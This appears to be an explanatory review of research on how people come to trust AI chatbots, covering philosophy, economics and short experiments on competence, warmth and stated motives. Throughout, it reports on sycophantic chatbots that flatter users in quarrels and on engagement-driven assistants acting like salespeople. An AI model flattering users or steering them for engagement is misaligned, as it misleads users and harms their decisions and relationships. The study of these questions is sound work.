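# How people come to trust AI systems, and whether that trust follows user welfare or engagement

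## What it means for trust in an AI system to follow care, capability or engagement

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to it because they expect it to act well. Someone who tells a chatbot a secret, or takes its advice about a medicine without checking, usually trusts it in this sense. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in machines since the 1970s, at first mostly in factories and cockpits. Most recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People bring these chatbots personal troubles as well as factual questions. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues note in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

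Suppose a man quarrels with a friend and asks a chatbot whether he was in the right. The chatbot replies that he was only standing up for himself. He likes the answer, trusts the chatbot a little more, and goes back to it after his next argument, but he does not call the friend. Students at Stanford had described exchanges like this to the computer scientist Myra Cheng, according to WYSU's radio report *AI's a suck up* (2026). Cheng and colleagues then found in experiments that people who received flattering replies about a conflict trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but were less willing to make amends.

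The man may have trusted the chatbot more because it seemed to understand quarrels, because it seemed to be on his side, or because he enjoyed hearing that he was right. If trust depends mostly on how capable a system seems, developers can win it by building better systems. If it depends on whether the system seems to care, they can win it by looking after users or by only appearing to. If a pleasant exchange is enough, people will come to trust whatever keeps them coming back, whether or not it benefits them.

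### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense differs from taking a risk and from predicting behavior. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the boss's reaction, but does not trust the boss enough to report bad news. Mayer and colleagues also held that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" For example, a user may trust a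 chatbot to check spelling but not to make a diagnosis.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, such as by following its advice or pasting its code into a program. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, risk comes only from acting on trust, and a person acts when their trust exceeds the risk they see. The same level of trust can therefore lead someone to cook a chatbot's recipe but not to change a dose of medicine on its advice.

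Reliance depends on more than trust and risk. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, lists workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the other factors. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. People also use systems they trust little. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it when stuck at two in the morning because nothing else was available. Another trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them so as not to bother them. These cases show that high trust and heavy reliance don't always occur together, though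 eight interviews cannot show how common this is.

Trustworthiness, a third concept, refers to the qualities of a system and its maker that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. Lee and See give examples of people whose behavior did not match a system's trustworthiness. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

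Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that this mismatch is worse with chatbots than with industrial machines. Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and long exposure. Chatbot users tend to take fluent, polite writing as a sign of competence. The European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, by contrast, cover matters such as human oversight, robustness and data protection, most of which users cannot see in a conversation. Gulati and Oliver suggest that a company might lose users' trust by disclosing its chatbot's error rates. That is plausible, but they draw on earlier research and report no measurements of their own.

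### The grounds of trust, in people and in machines

After reviewing earlier theories, Mayer and colleagues concluded that three perceived characteristics explain most of why one person finds another trustworthy. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the other person seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

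Ability, honesty and care can each be missing while the other two are present. For example, an employee choosing a mentor might confide in a skilled and honest manager who has no particular attachment to them. That manager might use what they learn about the employee's mistakes for the good of the company. A kind manager who lacks ability might not know whom to tell about what, and could seriously damage the employee's career.

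Mayer and colleagues also predicted that the basis of trust changes over time. Early in a relationship, people know little about how the other party will treat them, so they rely on reputation and integrity. Benevolence matters more later, once people have seen how the other party treats them. If this holds for chatbots, a ten-minute experiment will tend to understate the importance of care to trust.

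Lee and See adapted the scheme to automation. Their three bases of trust correspond closely to the three characteristics of people:

| Between people | In machines | What a chatbot user might go by |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Its earlier answers turned out to be right |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the task | It shows its sources and its reasoning holds together |
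| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers made it | Its maker seems to want to help users |

Performance applies easily to AI systems, and it corresponds to what AI researchers call capability. Purpose is harder to apply. Lee and See noted that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and philosophers still dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Users can also know what a product is for without believing that its purpose is good for them. This distinction matters little with an autopilot, since pilot and manufacturer both want the plane to land safely. It may matter more when a chatbot's maker earns more the longer people talk to it. Perceived care is the user's belief that the system, or its maker, wants what is good for them, and a user can hold that belief about a commercial product whether or not it is true.

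These grounds may also take effect in a different order for AI systems than for people. Trust between people often starts with observed reliability and ends in faith. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with a lot of faith in it. A new chatbot user has similarly heard what the product is for before seeing how well it works.

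### How researchers measure trust

The simplest method is to ask people, using a questionnaire such as the widely used Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), which psychologists at Brown University developed for robots and other agents. In the first version (Ullman and Malle, 2019), respondents rate an agent from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very) on 16 terms such as "reliable", "skilled", "principled" and "sincere". They can also tick "Does Not Fit", so they don't have to judge the ethics of a simple machine. The researcher averages the ratings into separate scores for different dimensions of trust.

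That version had no items for benevolence. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe a study that led them to add some. In it, 92 people sorted 41 words connected with trust into groups of their own choosing and could then name the groups. The names fell into five clusters, and the most frequent name in one of them was "caring". The second version has 20 items. The reliable and competent items make up performance trust, and the ethical, transparent and benevolent items make up moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the benevolence items as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill".

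The distinction between performance and moral trust is close to the distinction between capability and perceived care. It is less certain how well people's ratings separate the two. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the five subscales often correlate above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and that statistical analysis usually finds two underlying factors instead of five. But in one study, learning that an agent had been kind changed participants' benevolence ratings more than their other ratings.

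*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an experiment with a humanoid robot, reports that moral trust dropped significantly after the robot violated participants' trust (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because only 14 participants remained after technical problems, and in so small a group a p-value of 0.07 is no evidence that performance trust held steady.

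A deeper problem is that most items on such questionnaires concern what the agent is like. They measure perceived trustworthiness, but a person can think well of a system without being willing to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues foresaw that this willingness would be the hardest part of their model to measure. Some scales come closer to measuring it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item scale whose scores changed when experimenters altered a system's trustworthiness. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

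The other method is to watch what people do. Typically, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and may then change the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It is more informative than counting how often people agree with the AI, since someone who agrees may have already held that view. But a changed answer measures reliance, and people may change answers for reasons other than trust, such as being tired or short of time. Trust scores also do not show whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, which research on calibrated trust examines. A study that collects only ratings or only behaviour can therefore easily confuse trust with reliance.

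### Welfare, engagement and approval

User welfare is how a person's life goes as a result of using a system. Researchers judge it by outcomes such as good decisions, mental health and relationships. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by minutes, messages, return visits or the share of users who stay. Approval is a user's immediate judgment of a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers.

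A user's approval, welfare and use of a system often rise together. A student who gets a clear explanation may like it, learn from it and come back. But in the case of the quarrel, the man approves of the answer and uses the chatbot more, while his friendship suffers. Someone who settles a tax question in a single message is better off and may have no reason to return for a year. A writer may give blunt comments a thumbs-down even though they improve the draft. An office worker may spend hours a day in a program they dislike because their employer chose it.

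Approval, engagement and welfare also differ in how long they take to observe. A company can record approval within seconds and engagement within days, using data from its own product. Welfare can take months to show, and much of the evidence lies outside the product, in the user's work or family life, so researchers often have to measure a substitute. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked people right after the exchange how willing they were to repair a conflict. They did not follow the friendships, and some of the people who discussed their own conflicts may have had good reason to stand firm.

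### Testing what trust follows

Trust follows something if changing that thing alone changes trust. To test whether trust follows perceived care, an experimenter could give two groups the same chatbot with the same answers, but tell one group that its maker earns more the longer people use it. If that group trusts the chatbot less, perceived care has affected trust. To test capability, the experimenter would vary how many answers are correct and keep the tone and the description of the maker the same. Trust may follow several things at once, and how much it follows each may depend on whether the person is asking about taxes or heartbreak.

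It is difficult to change one trait alone, as the test requires. Gulati and Oliver point to the halo effect, the tendency to infer from one good trait that someone or something has others. A warmer chatbot may also seem cleverer, so an experimenter who changes only its tone may change people's beliefs about both its warmth and its ability. Measuring both beliefs helps to show which of them changed.

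Perceived care, demonstrated care and benefit to the user can all differ. A chatbot that writes "I care about you" may raise perceived care without anyone sacrificing anything. Demonstrated care is conduct that serves the user's interest while sacrificing something of the provider's or some of the user's immediate pleasure. For example, a chatbot might urge a lonely user to close the app and ring their sister, although the company loses some use and the user may be annoyed. Whether the user benefits depends on how the call goes. Users can also benefit from a system that doesn't appear to care, such as a spelling checker.

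Trust can follow benefit only so far, because a benefit or harm can affect a user's trust only if the user, or someone who advises them, notices it and connects it with the system. The man enjoys the chatbot's reply at once and knows where it came from. If the friendship fades over the following year, he may never think of the chatbot as a cause.

Trust and use can also cause each other. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the result of each risk a person takes changes how they see the other party. Lee and See describe a similar loop with machines. People do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and have no reason to trust it more. A small difference in initial trust might lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand, after which their trust diverges further. So when heavy users report more trust in a survey, researchers cannot tell whether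 the trust or the use came first, or whether something else, such as loneliness, caused both. They can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different systems or amounts of use.

It also matters whether people are trusting the model that generates the text, the product built around it, or the company or institution that offers the product. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had its own customised chatbot. The 116 who used both that chatbot and ChatGPT reported more trust in the university's version, and thought it protected their privacy better and made things up less often. Most of the customisation was to the interface, including the university's logo and colours. The university also kept chats out of model training, so users had some grounds for thinking their data were safer.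 Because these differences came together, the survey cannot separate the effects of the logo, the privacy terms and people's trust in the university itself.

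## Arguments from philosophy and economics about when trust follows care

Philosophers disagree about whether users of the German university's chatbot could trust the software itself or only the university behind it. The answer depends on what trust adds to reliance, and many philosophers have thought that it adds an expectation of care. Economists have studied when a seller has reason to look after customers who cannot easily tell whether it is doing so.

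### Trust as an expectation of goodwill

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), began with how people react when others fail them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Someone whose friend repeats a secret, however, can rightly feel betrayed. The argument from this difference goes roughly as follows:

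1. If someone a person merely relies on fails them, disappointment is the fitting response. If someone they trust fails them, they may rightly feel betrayed.
2. This difference must come from what the person expected of the other.
3. It cannot come from expecting habit, fear or self-interest, because people can count on these even in someone who is indifferent to them or wishes them ill.
4. It can come from expecting goodwill.
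5. So trusting someone means relying on their goodwill as well as their competence.

Karen Jones defended a similar view in 1996 and added that people who trust someone expect that person to be moved to act by the thought of being counted on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of these theories, this addition helps explain why trust can be unwelcome. People may object to being counted on, though few mind being thought kind.

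People often both trust and rely on the same person. Baier described customers who rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. The people who run a chatbot company may likewise want its users to do well, but the case is harder when doing well means using the product less.

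Someone who means well can also go beyond what they were trusted to do. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple may mean well, but the parents trusted them only to care for the child. Similarly, a chatbot that kept recommending therapy to someone who wanted help with a letter would be exceeding its role, even if its designers had good intentions.

Critics deny that trust needs goodwill. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor for being professional and expects no goodwill. They also deny that relying on goodwill is enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones herself later gave up the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Goodwill leaves out too many cases of trust if it means friendly feeling, and it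 explains very little if it means any positive motive.

On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it, believing that they have a commitment to do it and will keep it, whatever their motives. This fits the doctor well, but it fits less well with a case that Andrew Kirton raised against it. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed.

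Trust follows perceived care by definition in Baier's account. Hawley's account allows a user to trust a company that keeps its promises without supposing that it cares about anyone. The philosophical arguments do not establish which expectation chatbot users have, and the expectation can be mistaken under either theory.

### Trust in people with a stake in the relationship

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that self-interest could support trust. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his 2002 account, in which one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests into account. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest".

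The account suits commercial relationships. A company that hopes to keep a subscriber for ten years has a reason to care whether its chatbot gives that subscriber good tax advice, even if nobody there feels affection for its customers.

Keeping a relationship going may require attention to only some of a person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest without losing them. He is reliable and, on Hardin's account, trustworthy, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reasons. Similarly, a company that wants users to stay has a reason to serve the interests whose neglect would drive them away, but much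 less reason to serve those whose neglect they wouldn't notice.

Baier proposed that trust in such relationships is morally sound only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Reliance on love or professional pride usually survives this knowledge, while reliance on gullibility or fear usually does not. A language-learning chatbot whose maker relies on users' wish to speak Spanish would probably pass this test. A companion chatbot whose maker relied on users not noticing that they had stopped seeing their friends would fail. Baier acknowledged that the test applies to two parties at a time and leaves out the wider network around them. This limits its use for chatbots, which may involve a model developer, a separate company that sells the product, and advertisers.

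### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. He says that to trust another party, a person must have confidence in it, believe it competent, be vulnerable to what it does, be open to betrayal by it, and have a suitable belief about its motive. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but fails the other two on both main accounts of motive. If trust requires goodwill, the trusted party must be able to feel something about the person relying on it, and AI feels nothing. If trust requires a moral commitment, the trusted party must be something that can properly be blamed, and AI is not. AI can satisfy a third, "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction that someone will do what is needed, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust.

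If a fault in a self-driving car's decision system causes a crash, he thinks the manufacturer should be held responsible. His practical worry is that calling the car itself trustworthy makes it easier for the manufacturer to avoid that responsibility.

Ryan confined his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Chatbots now do far more than the systems he had in mind, but his reasoning could extend to them, because greater ability would not by itself give them feelings or moral responsibility. A more important limit is that the argument concerns which attitudes are appropriate toward a machine. Users may still expect goodwill from a chatbot and act on that expectation, even if Ryan is right that this is a mistake.

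One reply is that people who say they trust an AI system really trust its maker. Ryan accepts that people can trust the maker. In his example, eBay users rely on the site's algorithms to show related products, but they trust the company to protect them from scams. The company's staff, unlike the software, can have goodwill or keep a commitment.

Nguyen doubts that trust in a technology can be explained entirely by trust in its makers. Developers do not fully understand or control what machine learning produces, and a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to it, whatever the manufacturer intended. Similarly, a well-meaning company could release a chatbot that gives harmful advice, and a user who knew only the company's motives would struggle to predict this.

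A second reply is that people can trust a machine itself without it having feelings. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) build on Hawley's work and define trust in terms of explicit or implicit "contracts". A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it really can keep it. The contract might be to give correct answers, protect privacy, or avoid racial discrimination, and a model can be trustworthy for one of these and not for another. The obligation still belongs to the developer because software does not make promises.

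Building on this definition, Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if trustworthiness causes it. A user might trust a model's predictions because the interface looks expensive. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both take money, but making this model worse would not change the user's trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and Miller suggest measuring trust, secretly changing how good the model is, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

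The test works for care as well as accuracy if someone first specifies the contract. For a chatbot that discusses personal problems, the contract might be "tell me when I am in the wrong". A researcher could then make the chatbot more or less willing to do that and see whether users' trust rose or fell accordingly. If the contract were only "make me feel better", a chatbot could fully meet it by flattering users.

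Nguyen goes further and argues that people can trust objects that have no commitments or goodwill. Trust in his sense is an unquestioning attitude, a disposition to rely on something without asking whether it will work. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step, whereas on a pavement the same walker trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen says that people feel betrayed when the ground gives way or their memory fails because they had made these things part of how they act. He offers this as one form of trust alongside trust in people, which can rest on goodwill.

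One of Nguyen's examples is a shopping list he shares with his spouse through Google's software. In the shop he buys what is on the list without wondering who added each item. This saves effort, but Google could change what he buys by altering the list. He calls people technologically gullible if they let new tools into their thinking this readily.

Unquestioning trust need not follow care. New climbers often come to trust the rope this way by jumping off the wall until they get bored of being caught. Each fall gives them clear evidence about whether the rope will hold. Someone who stops checking a chatbot's answers may have gone through a similar process with much poorer evidence, namely that the answers were fluent and nothing obviously went wrong.

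O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. In a passage that Ryan quotes, she points out that people can trust deceivers and withhold trust from those who deserve it. A campaign to raise public trust in AI would do good or harm depending on which systems people came to trust more. To place trust well, users need some way to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

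### What users can find out about advice

Economists classify the qualities of products by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can check search qualities, such as the colour of a coat, before they pay. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of a restaurant's food, through use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use, or can judge only at great expense. One of their examples was appendix removal. The patient feels much the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so cannot tell whether the operation was necessary.

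A single chatbot has qualities of all three kinds. A new user can judge its tone in a free trial. A programmer learns whether its code works by running it. But someone who asks whether to leave a job, and then leaves, never sees how staying would have turned out. The benefit of personal advice is therefore largely a credence quality, even though users can tell at once how pleasant the advice is.

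Darby and Karni studied fraud, which is easiest when the same seller diagnoses a problem and sells the cure. A garage that both inspects and repairs a car can recommend work the car doesn't need. Companion apps are in a similar position, because the chatbot can influence whether a lonely user thinks talking to it more would help, and its maker sells the conversation.

### Costly acts and reputation

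Buyers who cannot observe a quality directly may look for signs of it. A chatbot's kind words are a poor sign that the company behind it cares about users, because an uncaring company can have a chatbot write them just as easily as a caring one can.

Users can learn more about whether a company cares from acts that an uncaring company would find too expensive. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that the free plan is enough for them, and the company loses a $20 sale. The customer is impressed and later brings in $10 of extra business. A company interested only in money ends up $10 worse off, so it would not design its chatbot to say this. A company that also values the customer's saving at $15 would consider itself $5 better off. A customer who knew these figures could infer from this advice that the company cared.

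If the later business is instead worth $30, the selfish company also gives the honest advice, because it makes $10 by doing so. The customer can no longer tell the company's motive from the advice, but is just as well off. Hardin would say that this customer has good reason to trust the company, while Baier would say that the customer is only relying on it.

Users also have to see that the company gave something up. The price of a subscription is public, but few people know what a company loses when its chatbot suggests taking a break, and it may lose nothing if most users ignore the suggestion. Bluntness is an even less certain sign. A harsh reply takes away some of the user's pleasure, but a company might choose a harsh style because its customers enjoy it.

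Concern for its reputation can lead a seller to treat customers well, whatever its motives. This requires that customers who discover bad treatment can leave, and that the business the seller then loses is worth more than what it gained. If slanted advice earns a company an extra $5 per user, and each user who finds out takes away $100 of future business, slanting the advice is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 5%. That chance is close to 100% for code that crashes, but it could easily be under 5% for advice about a marriage.

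Jacovi and Miller note that an expert's opinion can give non-experts a sound basis for trust. But users must then judge whether the expert deserves trust. Regulators and professional duties can also make up for what customers cannot observe.

### Chatbots as salespeople

Gulati and Oliver argue that people should think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople. They say research on selling finds that good salespeople listen, show empathy, adapt to the customer, and know their product, so customers feel understood and resist less. Chatbots reproduce many of these behaviours through fluent, polite and attentive replies. The organisation that deploys the chatbot decides its purpose, which may be to increase engagement, collect data, or steer users towards a purchase. They add that a chatbot, unlike a human salesperson, has no moral accountability. They point to OpenAI's announcement of advertising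 in ChatGPT as a sign that the conflict of interest is growing.

The comparison shows that trust can grow without any care behind it. Gulati and Oliver also claim that the objectives of chatbots are "rarely aligned" with users' well-being, which is harder to accept as a general statement because they present no data on how often the two conflict. A company that sells a coding assistant to businesses, for example, earns money largely because the code works.

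Salespeople also differ in how much they depend on repeat customers. Someone selling souvenirs to tourists will probably never see the same buyer again, while the owner of a village hardware shop sees the same people every week and loses them if he sells bad paint. Chatbot companies are more like the hardware shop, since many of their users return daily and can switch to a competitor. Gulati and Oliver list integrity among the traits that make salespeople effective. If honesty helps to sell, competition may sometimes reward it.

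The strength of this objection depends on what customers can see. A company that relies on repeat customers has a strong reason to fix wrong answers that users will catch, but a weaker reason to offer unwelcome advice whose value appears years later, if ever. Competition could make matters worse in such cases, because a rival can win users by being more agreeable, and short experiments have found that people do trust flattering chatbots.

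### An illustrative model

A simple model combines these arguments. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose that a user's trust in an assistant depends equally on its competence and on how much it seems to care. The user judges care by results where they can observe them, and by how agreeable the assistant is where they cannot:

Trust = 0.5 × competence + 0.5 × (q × benefit + (1 − q) × agreeableness)

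Here q is the share of outcomes that the user later observes. All quantities run from 0 to 1. A flatterer has competence 0.8, agreeableness 0.9 and benefit 0.3. A candid assistant has the same competence, but agreeableness 0.4 and benefit 0.8.

| Share of outcomes observed (q) | Trust in the flatterer | Trust in the candid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
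| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The user trusts the flatterer more when q is below 0.5 and the candid assistant more when q is above 0.5. The same person might therefore prefer the candid assistant for programming, where most mistakes become apparent, and the flatterer for advice about quarrels.

The crossing point depends on how agreeable and competent the assistants are. If the candid assistant became more tactful, raising its agreeableness to 0.7 without making its advice worse, it would overtake the flatterer once the user observed about 29% of outcomes. If it stayed as blunt but its competence rose to 0.9, it would overtake the flatterer at 40%. Honest developers can therefore win trust by making their assistants more tactful or competent, as well as by waiting for users to notice results.

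The model also illustrates Jacovi and Miller's idea of warranted trust. If someone lowered the benefit of the assistant's advice by 0.2, trust would fall by 0.1 when the user saw every outcome and would not change when the user saw none. In the second case, the part of trust that concerns care is entirely unwarranted.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats competence and care as separate, which leaves out the halo effect that would help the flatterer. A high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, although few people would trust a kind surgeon who could not operate. The model also omits costly signals, what users have heard from others, and what they believe about the company. Finally, it assumes that users correctly interpret the outcomes they see, but they may blame good advice for a bad result caused by luck.

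Benefit is also hard to reduce to a single number. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. Whether the advice was good depends on whether the hiker wanted speed or safety. They argue that attempts to match trust to trustworthiness assume a known right answer and stable goals, and that AI systems may change their users' goals. Someone who talks to a flattering AI system for a year might come to value agreement more and candour less, and would then rate the system's benefit more highly than they would have at the start.

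Finally, the model holds q fixed, but q may fall as trust rises. A user who trusts an assistant in Nguyen's unquestioning way stops checking its answers and so notices fewer of its mistakes. A flatterer that gained trust early could then keep it even on subjects where the user could once have caught its errors.

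## Short experiments on capability, warmth and stated motives

Researchers can vary how capable a chatbot is, how friendly it sounds or what they tell people about its purpose, and then ask those people how much they trust it. Most of these experiments last less than an hour, so they show what affects people's initial trust.

### Competence and warmth in the same chatbot

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied competence and warmth together. Their 115 participants came from the University of Southern California's pool of research volunteers and the Los Angeles area, and had an average age of 21. Each person talked with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about one of four topics: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice.

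For 58 of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's competence and warmth each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, giving nine combinations. Each person had two exchanges with every combination. After each pair of exchanges, they answered questions on a 7-point scale, including "To what extent do you trust this AI?" The other 57 went through the same procedure, but the instructions varied cognitive empathy (working out the user's point of view) and affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings).

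The table shows how many points average trust rose as each trait increased:

| Trait | Minimal to medium | Medium to maximal | Minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 0.34 | 2.31 |
| Warmth | 0.54 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.53 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The chatbot's competence affected trust almost four times as much as its warmth, even though people noticed changes in both about equally. Between the lowest and highest levels of each trait, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points and ratings of its competence by 3.0. Warmth also made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human, while competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

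The experiment is only weak evidence that capability matters most for trust. About 85% of the effect of competence came from the step between the minimal and medium levels, and the minimal-level chatbot had been instructed to be inept. Few people choose between an inept chatbot and a decent one. The step from medium to maximal competence is closer to the choice they face, and it added only a third of a point (p = 0.049).

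The sample was also small and young, and the study measured trust with a single question. That question does not separate trust in a chatbot's answers from trust in its intentions, and someone who has just asked about cell biology is probably rating the answers. Average trust did not differ significantly between factual and personal topics, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Google paid for part of the work and employs three of the authors, though the results do not obviously favour the company.

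The halo effect complicates the comparison further. Kadambi and colleagues found that raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal also made people rate it 0.9 points warmer, and raising its warmth made them rate it 0.4 points more competent. The instructions for cognitive empathy raised ratings of competence by 0.8 points but ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.3. People may have trusted that chatbot more because its answers were more to the point, rather than because they felt understood. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raised trust in a chatbot's performance as well as its morals.

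People partly separate their judgments of an AI system's ability from their judgments of its benevolence. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant built into an online platform, reports that seeming intelligent was most strongly associated with trust in the assistant's ability (a standardised coefficient of 0.65) and less strongly with belief in its benevolence (0.36). Seeming like a person was still associated with belief in its benevolence after the analysis controlled for perceived intelligence. These are correlations, so they do not show which impression came first.

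In these studies, too, competence means how competent the assistant appears. Experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people relied more on an accurate assistant than on an inaccurate one only if they learned the right answers as they went along.

### Friendliness, and whose interests a system serves

Adding friendliness to a chatbot that is already friendly seems to do little. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults whether an imaginary city should adopt a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half the participants, it also used greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis.

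People noticed the extra warmth, but it did not significantly change their trust. They rated even the neutral version 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, which fits the levelling off that Kadambi and colleagues found. Warmth did not detectably change their decisions either. In every version of the chat, between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget later rejected it. Participants had nothing at stake, however. Fifteen minutes is also little time for warmth to have an effect, so trials that last for weeks test it better.

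Warmth can also mean that a system is meant to benefit the user. Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) used this sense in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice* and found the opposite ranking from Kadambi and colleagues. *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, a summary from their university, the Technion, describes a choice between two systems that recommend car insurance. One had learned from 1,000 insurance plans and was built to help people like the participant. The other used a state-of-the-art network that had learned from a million plans, but was built to help insurance agents make better offers. Most people chose the weaker system that was meant for them. The research as a whole had more than 1,600 participants.

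The two results are compatible. A brusque biology tutor still teaches biology, but a powerful algorithm that works for the seller may be useless or even harmful to the buyer. The insurance study is limited because participants read descriptions of the systems and never saw their recommendations. Participants also chose a system instead of rating their trust, and they may have thought 1,000 plans were enough.

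Descriptions can also raise expectations that a system then fails to meet. According to *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people were about twice as interested in trying a system when a metaphor presented it as highly competent (2.95 against 1.5 on an index of interest). A warm description helped less (2.48 against 1.96). But in the same study, after people had worked with an agent, those who had read a less competent description rated it more highly. Human operators secretly played the agents without knowing which description people had read, so the agents performed equally well. A company that advertises its chatbot as caring might run into the same problem, though the study did not test this.

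### Beliefs about a chatbot's motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) came close to testing perceived care on its own. The researchers recruited 310 people to try a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before a conversation of about half an hour, they told one randomly chosen group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, a second that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*).

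In each group, about half the people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. The rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The supplementary data to *Influencing human–AI interaction* give these average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the 160 people who used GPT-3:

| Statement | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
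|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| You want to talk to it again | 4.52 | 3.63 | 3.48 |
| You would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

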